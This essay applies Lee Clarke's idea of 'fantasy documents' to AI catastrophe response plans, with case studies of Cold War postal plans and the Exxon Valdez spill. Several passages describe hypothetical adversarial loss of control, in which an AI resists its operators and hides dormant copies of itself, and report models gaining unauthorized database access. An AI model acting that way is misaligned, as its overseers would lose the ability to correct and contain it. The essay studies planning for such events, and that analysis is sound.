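# Fantasy documents in disaster planning and the credibility of AI catastrophe response plans

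## Background: disaster plans and the documents written for AI catastrophes

A contingency plan is a document in which an organization settles in advance who will do what in a given emergency. A hospital's plan for a power cut, for example, lists which wards get power first and who carries batteries to the patients on ventilators. The hospital owns generators and fuel, and its engineers test the generators on a schedule. Power cuts are common, so some of the staff have lived through one and can correct whatever went wrong last time.

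A plan to regain control of an AI system that has copied itself across the internet would involve cutting off what the system depends on. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five such things: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and the power supply. A great many firms and governments in many countries own these, and nobody has yet had to shut them down for this purpose. The plan might still be good, but its writers cannot check it the way an engineer checks a generator.

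The sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy document" for a plan that promises control over a disaster, even though the organization lacks the experience or means to achieve it, and that serves mainly to persuade. He was writing about hazards such as oil spills and nuclear accidents. AI companies and governments have since begun to write plans for an AI catastrophe, which raises the question of how credible those plans are.

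### What a plan contains and who asks for it

Most contingency plans have similar parts. They define a trigger, which is the event or instrument reading that puts the plan into effect, and give someone the authority to declare that it has occurred. They assign each task to a named person or post, and list equipment, outside help and people to notify. Careful planners also write down the conditions for returning to normal work. Staff rehearse the plan, on paper or in the field, and so find problems such as an out-of-date telephone number or a generator in a basement that floods before an emergency.

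Disaster response is harder when several organizations have to act together. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes how older fields deal with this. In each, someone assigned the job of coordinating before a crisis. The International Health Regulations require governments to report warning signs of an outbreak within set time limits, even when they are unsure what the signs mean. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents, so that officials in different countries don't have to argue over terms during one. In the United States, each sector of critical infrastructure has a lead federal agency that convenes owners and operators through permanent channels.

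Organizations seldom write such plans for themselves alone. Regulators can require a plan as a condition of doing business. When people sue over an accident, a judge or jury has to decide whether the company took reasonable care, and its plan, or the lack of one, is evidence. Insurers who sell cover against cyberattacks often ask applicants how they would respond to one. People who live next to a reactor or a chemical works want to know what would happen to them in an accident.

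Much of the demand for AI catastrophe plans now comes from regulators. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) describes the duties in the first two jurisdictions to act. Companies that have signed the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must maintain a safety and security framework and give the EU's AI Office each update. In California, large developers must publish a framework, and if they materially change it, they must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, notes that California's law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. According to the report, these laws let companies design their own precautions because companies hold most of the technical expertise, and the state then checks what they claim about those precautions.

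### The stages of incident response

Incident response is the work that begins once something has gone wrong. Gruetzemacher divides it into detection, verification, containment, removal of the threat, and recovery. This order closely follows computer security guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST (2025) has since revised that guidance so that organizations treat incident response as part of their general management of cyber risk.

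An ordinary computer intrusion shows how the stages fit together. Suppose a thief has got into a bank's systems with a stolen password. In the detection stage, a monitoring program flags a login at three in the morning. In verification, an analyst has to rule out innocent explanations, such as an employee travelling abroad. In containment, the bank disconnects the affected machines so that the thief can get no further, but the thief's software is still on them. Staff then delete the software and cancel the password before reconnecting the machines and restoring lost files from backups.

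The order of these steps matters a great deal, because a bank that reconnects before removing the software will face the same problem again. Gruetzemacher makes the same point about an AI system that works against its operators, which might leave dormant copies of itself on scattered devices and restart as soon as people relax the containment. Detection and verification are also difficult because some incidents could be over before people can make decisions.

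### Disasters, catastrophes and normal accidents

A plan's value depends on the scale of the event it covers. The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli, a founder of the Disaster Research Center, argued in *Emergencies, Disasters and Catastrophes Are Different Phenomena* (2000) that everyday emergencies, disasters and catastrophes differ in kind. In a disaster, he wrote, the emergency services must work with many unfamiliar groups, give up some of their independence and work to different standards. A catastrophe wrecks most of a community's buildings, including those of the emergency services. Officials cannot do their usual jobs, everyday life largely stops, and neighbouring towns cannot send help because they have been hit too.

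Quarantelli wrote in the Social Science Research Council's *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters* that Hurricane Katrina had strengthened this view among some researchers. The difference matters to planners because a hospital plan that relies on fuel lorries from the next county will work in a local power cut and may work in a bad storm, but in a catastrophe the lorries will not come.

Charles Perrow, also a sociologist, asked why serious accidents keep happening in industries that spend heavily on preventing them. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that in some systems, such as nuclear plants, the parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee, and a failure in one part spreads to others before anyone can intervene. Perrow called the occasional serious accident in such a system "normal" because it is a property of the system, not because it happens often. This is a problem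 for planners because the next accident may unfold in a way that matches none of the triggers in their plan.

### What counts as an AI catastrophe

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, such as physical injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property. An incident need not be large to meet this definition. The term "catastrophic" is used with at least two very different meanings.

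California law sets a threshold for catastrophic risk. According to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or does over $1 billion in damage. The law counts only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carries out certain cyberattacks or serious crimes, or escapes the control of the people who built it or use it. The World Internet Conference, by contrast, groups catastrophic risks with existential ones and uses the terms for harm that is widespread, hard to reverse and possibly a threat to humanity's long-term survival.

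Neither quite matches Quarantelli's idea of a catastrophe. California's legislators counted casualties and dollars, whereas Quarantelli looked at how much capacity to respond is left. A plane crash can kill more than fifty people and leave every hospital, road and fire station in the city undamaged. So an event that ordinary emergency services know how to handle could still be catastrophic in California's sense, and a plan that is adequate for that event may not help with a larger one.

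Three types of catastrophe recur in the documents. A large cyberattack, such as one on a power grid or payment system, is the first of these to have a visible basis in current events. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working exploits for them without human guidance, at a cost that could be under $50 a run. According to the Carnegie report, models have also gained unauthorized access to external databases.

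Another worry is biological weapons. A model could help a person with modest training make a dangerous pathogen, or help an expert make a new one. The model's role might end well before the emergency begins. Once people are falling ill, the emergency is an epidemic, and health agencies, not the company that trained the model, have the laboratories, vaccines and quarantine powers.

The remaining type is loss of control. Gruetzemacher adopts the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition, in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". A response plan can help only if regaining control is possible, however difficult. The impossible case can only be addressed earlier, by changing the world so that people would still be able to regain control. One of Gruetzemacher's examples of such a change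 is a physical switch, controlled by people, that can quickly shut down energy infrastructure.

Gruetzemacher also separates adversarial from accidental loss of control. In an adversarial case, an AI system intentionally undermines human control and adapts to whatever its operators try, so the response has to escalate from closer monitoring and isolation to shutting down networks and computing, and at the extreme to shutting down power and production. The authorities would accept the catastrophic side effects of that last step to prevent something worse. In an accidental case, no AI system is trying to undermine human control. Many AI agents might, for example, compete for energy or money so fast that nobody can intervene, which comes close to what Perrow described. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers for these cases, like the rules that halt trading on a falling stock exchange,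 because breaking the connection between the agents stops the trouble.

The extreme measure, turning off the power grid to contain an AI system, shows how plans can conflict. Gruetzemacher points out that loss of power could directly affect life-support equipment. A shutdown would create a power emergency in every hospital at once, under the conditions that Quarantelli called a catastrophe.

Companies do not all plan for the same dangers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, tabulates the threats that twelve company frameworks covered in December 2025. Eleven cover biological or chemical weapons, and about as many cover cyberattacks. Only two, those of Naver and xAI, list loss of control by name, but others cover related risks. Google DeepMind lists misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), and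 Magic lists a model's ability to replicate itself. Several companies also track whether AI can automate AI research, which could speed up the development of the other dangerous capabilities. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice have less choice about which risks to cover. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the organization FAR.AI, they must by default manage four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

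### Safety frameworks, response procedures and government plans

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for handling dangerous capabilities in its models. In it, the company defines capability thresholds, commits to testing whether a model has crossed one, and specifies the safeguards it will apply if so. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. A promise to take a stated measure if a model reaches a stated capability is called an if-then commitment.

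Twelve developers had published a safety framework by September 2026, according to Zhu, who collected every public version of each. METR counted the same number in December 2025 and named them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Twenty companies had promised to publish one, sixteen at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 and four later. According to METR's undated list *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the other eight had published nothing of the kind, among them Mistral, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Some important developers are not among the twenty. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that two of these, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, had no published framework either.

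A developer's incident-response procedure applies later, when a model has already done harm or is doing it. It covers matters such as who can withdraw the model from use, how staff trace what it did, and whom the company informs. Mengesha classes testing a model before release and withholding it as prevention, and says response planning assumes that prevention has failed. In practice, one document can cover both prevention and response. Orrick notes that California's law requires a developer's framework to describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The Future of Life Institute credits Z.ai with some incident-response infrastructure, even though Z.ai has published no framework.

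Governments' emergency plans cover actions that no company has the authority to take, such as ordering a national network to shut down or asking another state to act. They are harder to count than company frameworks because a state's arrangements for AI may be spread across laws, institutions, standards, incident reporting and international cooperation. The World Internet Conference had to look at all of these when it examined public information on the readiness of 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. The relevant plan may not have AI in its title. If somebody released a pathogen that a model had helped to design, officials would probably turn first to their pandemic plan.

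## What makes a plan a fantasy document

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Clarke examined corporate and government plans for reactor meltdowns, huge oil spills and nuclear war. He concluded that many were rhetoric. Nobody could have carried them out, but they symbolized control and order to the public and to the organizations themselves.

The name came from a research trip to Alaska after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. In the public library of Valdez, where the Trans-Alaska Pipeline ends, Clarke found that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. He was already studying contingency plans for nuclear war. In the 2010 essay *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, Clarke recalled telling a former oil worker in an Anchorage bar that the plans "read like fantasy documents".

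### The parts of Clarke's definition

Clarke's more technical term for a fantasy document is a symbolic plan. In the 2010 essay, he wrote that planners who produce these documents over-promise what officials, experts and organizations can deliver. They also substitute wishful thinking for expertise and history, so the plans cannot guide anyone in an emergency. An operational plan, by contrast, matches what an organization can do, and its staff can follow it.

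Clarke did not think all planning is empty. In his review of the book for *Administrative Science Quarterly*, the sociologist Mauro Guillén noted that it includes several disasters in which realistic planning reduced the damage. A plan can also be both operational and reassuring. A hospital's plan for a power cut may comfort patients' families, but the generators would start even if no family had read it.

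Above all, the planners in Clarke's cases lacked relevant experience. On his website, Clarke describes the book as a study of planning for massive disasters "without the benefit of experience". Lacking experience is worse than lacking equipment such as ambulances, which planners can at least count, because without a record of similar events they don't know which of their assumptions are wrong.

Guillén (2001) thought the book's key contribution was to explain how organizations turn uncertainty into acceptable risk. An insurer that covers houses against fire faces a risk, because it can use records of thousands of fires to estimate how many to expect next year. Someone without such records faces uncertainty. Officials can't easily weigh an uncertain danger against the benefits of a power station, because they have no definite estimate of the danger. A plan makes the danger look definite. Its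 writers state how many people would need help, how long helping them would take and which agency would do it. Officials can then discuss whether the remaining danger is acceptable, although nobody has learned anything new about it.

A 1972 study led by the US Joint Chiefs of Staff is a good example of turning uncertainty into numbers, though it was a forecast and not a response plan. Clinton St. Quarterly (1985) described it in an excerpt from the book *The Day After World War III*. The researchers used a computer to simulate a nuclear attack of 6,800 megatons and concluded that the United States "could survive, continue the conflict and recover". They predicted that six years after the war, survivors would have roughly the living standard of 1965, except in car production, and that a year later they would be back to that of 1970. These figures were per person, and a 1979 study questioned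 whether it would count as recovery if ten survivors lived at the old standard.

### Apparent affinities and the claim to expertise

Organizations often take the numbers and procedures in their plans from a more familiar disaster. Clarke called the claimed likeness between the two disasters an apparent affinity, and the chapter on it is subtitled "Normalizing Danger through Simile". The main example in Guillén's summary is electric utilities, which know what storms and floods do and how to respond because these events cut off electricity all the time. Accidents at nuclear plants are rare and much harder to deal with, but the utilities planned for them using blueprints that had worked for natural disasters. Civil defence planners did the same when they likened nuclear war to a local flood or fire, as did oil companies when they based their plans for huge spills on small ones.

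Anyone who plans for something new has to reason by analogy from something old. But two events can be alike in many respects and still differ in the one on which the response depends, in which case their affinity is merely apparent. Suppose a fire brigade that has put out a hundred fires in low buildings writes a plan for a thirty-floor tower. The fires burn in much the same way, and the crews and hoses are the same. But the brigade's ladder reaches only the seventh floor, and its work in low buildings hasn't taught it how to rescue people above that.

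The affinity also supports a claim to expertise. A utility's engineers are experts on storms, and if a reactor accident is like a storm, they are experts on reactor accidents too. Clarke put this more harshly, saying that experts have to "reconstruct history and fabricate tales" to show that they have the right knowledge and experience for the job.

According to Clarke, fantasy documents serve to convince people that dangerous systems are safe and that experts are in charge. A regulator needs a plan to approve, while someone who lives near a plant wants to know how she would get her children out. Few of these readers can test what they read. Clarke observed that people have grown more sceptical of big organizations but still have to depend on them for protection from big dangers.

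### Why nobody needs to scheme

Clarke argued that fantasy documents come out of social and political conflict, most of it between organizations. The parties include companies, regulators, local governments, courts, consulting firms, protest groups and the press. Guillén stressed that this account is more complicated than a story about powerful people deceiving everyone else, and considered it an important step forward.

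A made-up case shows how this could happen. A company wants to open a chemical works next to a town, and residents who oppose it ask how they would escape a gas leak. The local newspaper takes up the question. The regulator cannot grant a licence until somebody answers it, so the company hires consultants, who adapt a plan they wrote for a smaller site. The residents sue. The judge, who is not an expert on gas clouds, asks whether the plan covers everything the regulations require, and it does. Everyone acted for a reason they could defend in public, and nobody set out to produce a fantasy. Even the residents contributed by demanding a plan, although they wanted safety or no chemical works.

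Clarke was more accusing in his 2010 essay, where he wrote that governments and oil companies were "perpetrating a huge charade" and blamed both those who fail to anticipate the worst case and those who create fantastical plans. The two positions are compatible, since conflict can explain why a plan exists while the people who signed it remain responsible for what they promised. But the parties to such a conflict are seldom equal. In the made-up case, the company pays the consultants and knows the most about its own tanks, so an account in which everybody contributes should still identify who had the power to say that the plan would not work.

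Karl Weick, an organizational psychologist at the University of Michigan, reviewed Clarke's book in the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management*. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist known for a study of the Challenger disaster, wrote that it achieved "a revolution in understanding plans as an organizational activity", in a comment Clarke reproduces on his website. Endorsements are always generous, but Vaughan identified what was new in the book. Clarke treated a plan as something an organization does, with its own causes and effects even if the disaster never comes.

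### Mail after a nuclear war

The clearest of Clarke's cases is the US Postal Service's plan to deliver mail after a nuclear war. According to the U.S. Postal Service's *The Postal Service's Role in Civil Defense during the Cold War* (2021), President Truman told every federal agency in 1952 to plan for the continuity of its essential functions in an emergency. The Postmaster General issued the postal version three years later. A later executive order set out each agency's duties after an attack. The Postal Service's duty was to forward mail, but the order did not establish whether anyone could do so in those conditions.

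The plan started with the chain of command. The head of every postal facility had to list successors in case an attack killed or cut off the person in charge. If Washington were destroyed, Memphis would run the national service, and if Memphis were destroyed too, San Bruno in California would take over, according to Barkus's *Nuclear Mail* (1982), an artwork whose text retells the news of that summer. This is the soundest part of the plan, because any organization can name a deputy. But a deputy in San Bruno would also have needed working sorting offices, fuel and staff, which a list of successors doesn't provide.

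In 1959 the Postal Service sent every post office in the country a carton each of two new forms. Survivors could use the Safety Notification Card to tell relatives they were alive, and the Emergency Change of Address Card to have their letters forwarded. By 1982 the plan ran to 300 pages, according to a *New York Times* article summarized in FreightWaves' *Postal News Daily Report June 8, 2017* (2017). Government officials ridiculed it, in part because post offices were stocking 2,000 change-of-address forms.

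Clinton St. Quarterly described the procedure set out in the manual, which was revised in 1981. Survivors would hear a recorded announcement on whichever radio stations still worked. They would go to a post office or welfare office that was still open and fill in a card addressed to the postmaster at their old post office, even if they knew that office was out of operation. The card would then go to a Postal Concentration Center in one of several "areas of maximum safety" that the planners had already chosen. Workers there would test it for dangerous radioactivity and file it by the first letter of the surname. The manual recommended a plastic tray for this, stock item 1262, which was by then obsolete.

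Survivors were also to fill in cards for the dead, Clinton St. Quarterly reported, so that the postal service could return letters to their senders with a note that the addressee had died. Letters with no return address would go to the Dead Mail. Other standby orders let postmasters burn stamps to keep them out of enemy hands and banned money orders payable in the attacking country.

Postal clerks know how to do almost every step of the plan, because they forward letters and sort cards by surname every day. The apparent affinity lies in this resemblance to routine work, since the planners treated a nuclear war as a very large number of people moving house. But experience with ordinary moves could not show them whether there would be electricity for the radios, whether clerks would come to work, or whether the roads to the concentration centres would still exist. When members of Congress examined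 the plan in the early 1980s, Guillén recounts, they asked which survivors would still be writing letters or paying bills, and who would be left to open the envelopes and bank the money. The service's civil defence coordinator, Ralph Jusell, said "Those that are left will get their mail" in the hearing reported by TIME's *Americana*.

The same skills work well in a smaller disaster. When Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, the Postal Service already had a working delivery network and an address system that could track displaced people, according to slides published by the Postal Regulatory Commission. The hurricane destroyed post offices in one region but left the rest of the country's network standing, so a change-of-address card was a sensible tool.

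Some of the service's other civil defence work was real. According to its own history, post offices took part in annual drills, about 1,500 postal workers ran an amateur radio network, and 6,000 had learned to use radiation meters by 1968. These workers might have been useful after an attack on one or two cities. The programme was a fantasy only in its promise of a national mail service after a national catastrophe.

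It is less obvious that the plan served mainly to persuade. The manual described the aims of the address-card programme as "essentially of a welfare or morale nature", which comes close to admitting that its value was symbolic. But this meant the morale of survivors after an attack, whereas Clarke was concerned with reassuring audiences beforehand. By 1982 the plan was reassuring very few people, and TIME listed the postage-free cards among government ideas that seemed "starkly irrational". A fantasy document can evidently fail at persuasion too. The plan's most dependable audience may have been inside the government, where each agency had to show that it had carried out the president's order.

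A 1956 government manual on mortuary services, written for the same war, warned that customary burials might be impossible and that relatives might never be able to identify many of the dead. It estimated that thirty men could identify about 800 bodies in an eight-hour shift, and would have a week at most before decay made the work extremely unpleasant. Each team of thirty could therefore identify 5,600 bodies, so a city with 100,000 dead would need some 540 trained men for identification alone. The rates may have been optimistic, but a mayor could use them to estimate how far short the city would fall. The change-of-address programme came with a tray and a filing rule, but a postmaster could not use them to work out how many cards the system could handle before it broke down.

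### Lies, optimism and paper compliance

A plan is a fantasy document if it promises more than anyone could deliver, even if the person who wrote it believed the promise. Lying, however, depends on belief. An executive who writes that the company has six rescue boats, knowing it has none, is lying, and the plan may well be a fantasy document too. If the executive believes the boats exist, the statement is no longer a lie, but the plan still promises just as much that nobody can deliver. Clarke allowed for sincere belief when he wrote of the governments and oil companies in the Gulf that "they may well believe in it".

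Honest over-optimism is harder to distinguish from fantasy. A builder who promises a house in ten months and takes fourteen has made a bad forecast, but the customer can look at the builder's last five houses and add four months to the estimate. The builder also has the tools and workers to finish eventually. A fantasy document has no comparable record to correct it against, and more time or money would not necessarily make the plan work. Over-optimism can turn into fantasy gradually. A planner who extrapolates from small disasters to slightly larger ones is being optimistic, but if the extrapolation goes far enough, the record stops being evidence. Clarke's concept doesn't specify where that happens, and the point probably differs for each hazard.

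Paper compliance is a broader phenomenon, and the classic account of it is a 1977 article by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, "Institutionalized Organizations: Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony". They argued that organizations adopt many of their formal structures, such as departments, procedures and job titles, because the people around them believe a proper organization should have them. Meyer and Rowan called these shared beliefs myths. The structures bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they help with the work. Since following them to the letter might get in the way of the work, organizations often keep the two separate, a practice known as decoupling, and avoid inspecting too closely whether they match. Planning can be a ceremony in this sense. Dant and Francis (1998), in *Planning in Organisations*, quote the management scholar Henry Mintzberg, who found that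 the plans of the chief executives he studied "seemed to exist only in their heads".

Fantasy documents are often instances of paper compliance, but much paper compliance involves no fantasy, as with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In 2004 and 2005 the Ministry of Defence outsourced the Nimrod's safety case, the document that sets out the argument and evidence that a system is safe. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire after refuelling in the air over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, said in a speech that the exercise had produced a great deal of paper declaring the aircraft safe when "it manifestly was not". Haddon-Cave (2017) called this "paper safety" and said that the safety case had missed obvious risks. Because the risks were obvious, competent engineers could have found them. Nobody did the work needed to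 achieve the control claimed in the document, whereas in Clarke's cases no amount of work would have achieved it.

A fantasy document can start as a condition for beginning work. *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2022) describes safety documents that act as "enabling devices". For instance, a contract may say that work cannot start until a safety plan exists, so somebody writes the plan and the work starts. The paper argues that such a document can become decoupled from the actual danger. A plan required for a licence could easily serve the same purpose, and the licence does not depend on whether the hazard is manageable.

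The later history of the postal cards seems to fit Meyer and Rowan's account better than Clarke's. Congress repealed the Federal Civil Defense Act in 1994, ending the programme that the cards belonged to, but the Postal Service kept them in stock until 2018, and some post offices still had them in 2020. By then the cards were part of the inventory, and there can hardly have been anyone left for them to persuade.

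In *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009), political scientist Thomas Birkland applied Clarke's term to documents written after a disaster. He argued that "lessons learned" reports are often fantasy documents, because their purpose is to prove that some authority has "done something", and they are generally not about the real causes of the disaster or real solutions to it. It is also hard to test whether anyone has learned anything after an extreme event, so people tend to ignore the reports once they are out. Like Clarke's plans, the reports offer reassurance, but their claims are harder to disprove. A disaster can publicly disprove planners' claims that they could control it, whereas if nothing similar happens for thirty years, nobody may ever find out whether an organization learned from a past disaster.

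### Sincere plans and lucky plans

People who write a fantasy document may sincerely believe in it. At a Senate hearing in 1982, Senator Patrick Leahy told Louis Giuffrida, the director of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, that plans for recovery from nuclear war would delude the country into thinking it could survive one. Giuffrida replied that it was better to have a realistic long-term plan, and make every effort never to need it, than to have no plan at all. He called this "morally prudent", and nothing in the exchange suggests that he was pretending.

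Giuffrida's sincerity matters to how we judge him, but it does not make the plans more workable. The phrase "serves mainly to persuade" is better understood as a description of what a document does than of what its authors intended. A lucky charm serves mainly to reassure its owner, and it does so only because the owner believes it brings luck. Planners can likewise be persuaded by their own plans. Sincere planners may even be more convincing than cynical ones, and they are less likely to look for flaws.

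A plan that looks hopeless may succeed in a smaller disaster than the one it was written for, which wouldn't prove its critics wrong about the larger one. Suppose that a single warhead had hit one American city in 1983, and that the Postal Service's address cards had reunited thousands of families. The plan would have proved operational for an attack on one city, an event more like Hurricane Katrina than a nationwide nuclear war. It would have remained as doubtful as ever for the nationwide war, after which the Postal Service had also promised to deliver mail. According to the website We Are The Mighty, postal leaders conceded in 1982 that the plan would have been useless in an all-out exchange. If that is right, they recognized this limit themselves and had fewer illusions about the plan than their manual suggested.

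Suppose the full war had come and the cards had worked anyway. Whether the plan would still count as a fantasy document depends on how strong a claim the label makes. The publisher's description of *Mission Improbable* states that the plans "have no chance to succeed", which one success would refute. Clarke's own summary says more carefully that managers create the impression that they can do things that are "probably impossible", and that their rhetoric "may have no basis in fact or experience". This weaker claim could still hold after a lucky success. Critics would have to admit that the means existed, but they could still be right that the planners had no grounds for their confidence. Similarly, if someone with no medical training correctly diagnoses a rare illness, nobody should conclude that the diagnosis was sound. The weaker claim is the better one to use because, before a disaster,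 people can examine only the planners' grounds for confidence.

### Whether the label can be refuted before a disaster

If critics call a plan a fantasy only after it has failed, the term means little more than "failed plan". Clarke studied the Alaskan oil plans after the Exxon Valdez had run aground, so his judgement of them could be hindsight. The postal plan is better evidence that people can recognize a fantasy document in advance, because members of Congress could see what was missing even though no nuclear war ever tested it.

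Evidence can show that some parts of the definition do not apply to a plan. If a critic says that an organization lacks relevant experience, its managers can point to a comparable event that they handled. If the critic says that they lack the means, they can show the equipment working at the scale they promised. The claim that a plan serves mainly to persuade is much harder to refute. A critic can treat a detailed plan as a show of expertise and a vague one as empty, or dismiss drills as theatre while also faulting planners who hold none. If no evidence can count against the label, applying it gives no information about the plan. It is safer to establish first whether the plan could work, and to use persuasion only to explain why an unworkable plan exists.

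A lack of precedent does not by itself make a plan a fantasy. If it did, no one could ever plan for anything new. Clarke quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan as saying that "things that have never happened before happen all the time". NASA had never landed anyone on the Moon before July 1969, but its plan for doing so was not a fantasy, because its crews had already flown almost every part of the mission separately. Two months before the landing, Apollo 10 had taken a lander to within about ten miles of the surface.

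Clarke thought that planning for worst cases was "hard but not impossible", and he pointed out that the intelligence community already knew much of what it needed to imagine the attacks of September 11. Planners can therefore have relevant experience with parts of a plan even if nobody has tried the whole. Judging the plan requires determining whether its success depends on the untried parts. The Postal Service, for example, could rehearse sorting cards and using radiation meters, but it couldn't rehearse working after the country around it had been destroyed.

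## Oil-spill plans: Exxon Valdez and Deepwater Horizon

Unlike the plan for mail after a nuclear war, oil companies' plans for huge spills in American waters have been used twice, in Alaska in 1989 and in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. Investigators later counted the equipment and the barrels, so it is possible to compare what each company promised with what its crews managed.

Both plans relied on much the same tools. A boom is a floating barrier that keeps oil from spreading, and a skimmer lifts oil off the surface into a tank. Crews can also burn oil where it floats or spray it with dispersants, chemicals that break a slick into droplets. Dispersed oil stays in the sea, so it doesn't count as recovered.

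### Alyeska's plan and the Exxon Valdez

The Alyeska Pipeline Service Company, a consortium of oil companies, runs the Trans-Alaska Pipeline and the terminal in Valdez where tankers load. Its contingency plan also covered tankers crossing Prince William Sound to the ocean. One scenario in the plan was a spill of 8.4 million gallons (200,000 barrels). Alyeska estimated that crews would eventually recover about half of this oil at sea, according to *The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (Skinner and Reilly, 1989), an administration report to the President. The company aimed to begin its response within five hours.

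Shortly after midnight on 24 March 1989, the Exxon Valdez, which had left its shipping lane to avoid ice, ran onto Bligh Reef. The rocks tore open eight of its eleven cargo tanks, and 10.1 million gallons of oil escaped in less than five hours. The usual figure for the whole spill is 10.8 million gallons, about 29 percent more than in Alyeska's scenario. Alyeska had therefore imagined roughly the right accident, and Skinner and Reilly remarked on the similarity.

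Alyeska had promised to have a barge of clean-up equipment at any spill within five hours. That night the barge was empty. Workers had taken the equipment off to clean it after an earlier spill, and a winter storm had then damaged the bow. Several feet of snow covered much of the gear in the yard. Only one man on the crew could operate the forklift that brought the gear to the dock and the crane that lifted it aboard, so he went back and forth between them. Partway through, Alyeska switched its cranes to loading the pumps and hoses needed to take the remaining oil off the tanker. The barge reached the reef 14 hours and 24 minutes after Alyeska first heard of the accident.

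By sunset, crews had skimmed 210 barrels of oil, less than a tenth of one percent of the spill. They stopped because they had run out of tanks to hold it. Alyeska had asked that morning for permission to spray 50,000 gallons of dispersant, but there were fewer than 21,000 in the whole state, and the company had no aircraft equipped to spray them. The dispersant named in the plan required one gallon for every twenty of oil, or 540,000 gallons for this spill.

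The sea stayed calm for almost three days, about as long as anyone could expect in Alaska in March. On the third night, winds of 73 miles an hour scattered the slick and churned much of it into a brown froth. By then, crews had recovered, dispersed or burned about 1.5 percent of the oil. They kept working through the summer but never contained the rest, and some of it came ashore nearly 600 miles from the reef.

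### How Alaska came to approve it

Officials had been objecting to Alyeska's plans since the first draft in 1976. Randy Bayliss, a regional supervisor at Alaska's Department of Environmental Conservation, pointed out that the company had committed the same 11,000 feet of boom to three different tasks. The department asked for about 60,000 feet, plus another 80,000 feet stationed around the sound with six boats, but Alyeska refused both requests. The Coast Guard's regional commander found the plan generally "quite good", though he too urged the company to keep equipment nearer the sound's entrance. Federal and state officials approved the plan in June 1977, days before the first oil entered the pipeline. That December, Bayliss compared the plan's equipment list with what was at the terminal and found that 137 of the 170 items were broken or missing.

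Alaska had passed a law that gave it wide powers over tankers, but oil companies sued and a federal court left the state with little it could enforce. Later reviews focused on the plan's contents. In 1982 Dan Lawn, who ran the department's Valdez office, wrote that Alyeska's answers probably met the regulations on paper, but that in his experience the recovery rates it listed were 80 percent too high. Six months later the department approved the plan, explaining in a letter that a new scenario demonstrated "on paper" that Alyeska could clean up a major spill.

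Jim Woodle, a former Coast Guard officer who was Alyeska's marine superintendent at the terminal, warned the company's president in April 1984 that he seriously doubted it could contain even a medium-sized spill. Alyeska fired him within hours. Woodle later told investigators that inspectors could see five booms lined up at the terminal, but that the company kept two ready for drills and had never used the other three.

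The department pressed harder when the plan came up for renewal. One official suggested making Alyeska write detailed scenarios to show where the plan was weak. In 1986 Alyeska supplied a scenario for a 200,000-barrel spill. It also told the department that the most likely spill was 1,000 to 2,000 barrels and that a 200,000-barrel spill should happen once in 241 years. Alyeska's equipment and crews were for the likely spill, so the plan described a response to a spill at least a hundred times larger than the company was equipped for. The department held an unannounced drill, with floating oranges in place of oil, and gave conditional approval in June 1987.

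The 241-year figure may have been reasonable, and one accident can't refute it. But even if it was right, there was about a 12 percent chance of such a spill over thirty years of tanker traffic, high enough for a state to want more than a scenario.

George Nelson, Alyeska's president at the time, said the plan was a good one for the most likely spill. Some evidence supports this. In January 1989 the tanker Thompson Pass leaked about 71,000 gallons at the terminal, where crews had already put a boom around the ship. Even Lawn, a persistent critic, gave them an A for the initial containment, though only a C overall. Polasek (1989), in *Statement of Theo L. Polasek*, argued on Alyeska's behalf that the reviewers knew what they were approving, because the company had told them that even a 4,000-barrel spill would leave oil on the shore.

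The estimates Clarke quotes for a spill of that size are consistent with Polasek on this point. Alyeska expected 1,600 of the 4,000 barrels to reach land, but it also expected to recover 1,500 of those and leave only 100 barrels of the whole spill uncollected. Clarke found no experience with real spills behind such numbers. In his account, the plan relied on an "apparent affinity", or supposed resemblance, to small spills on fairly enclosed water, where crews can succeed. The comparison was tempting because Alyeska could handle small spills, as the boom around the Thompson Pass showed.

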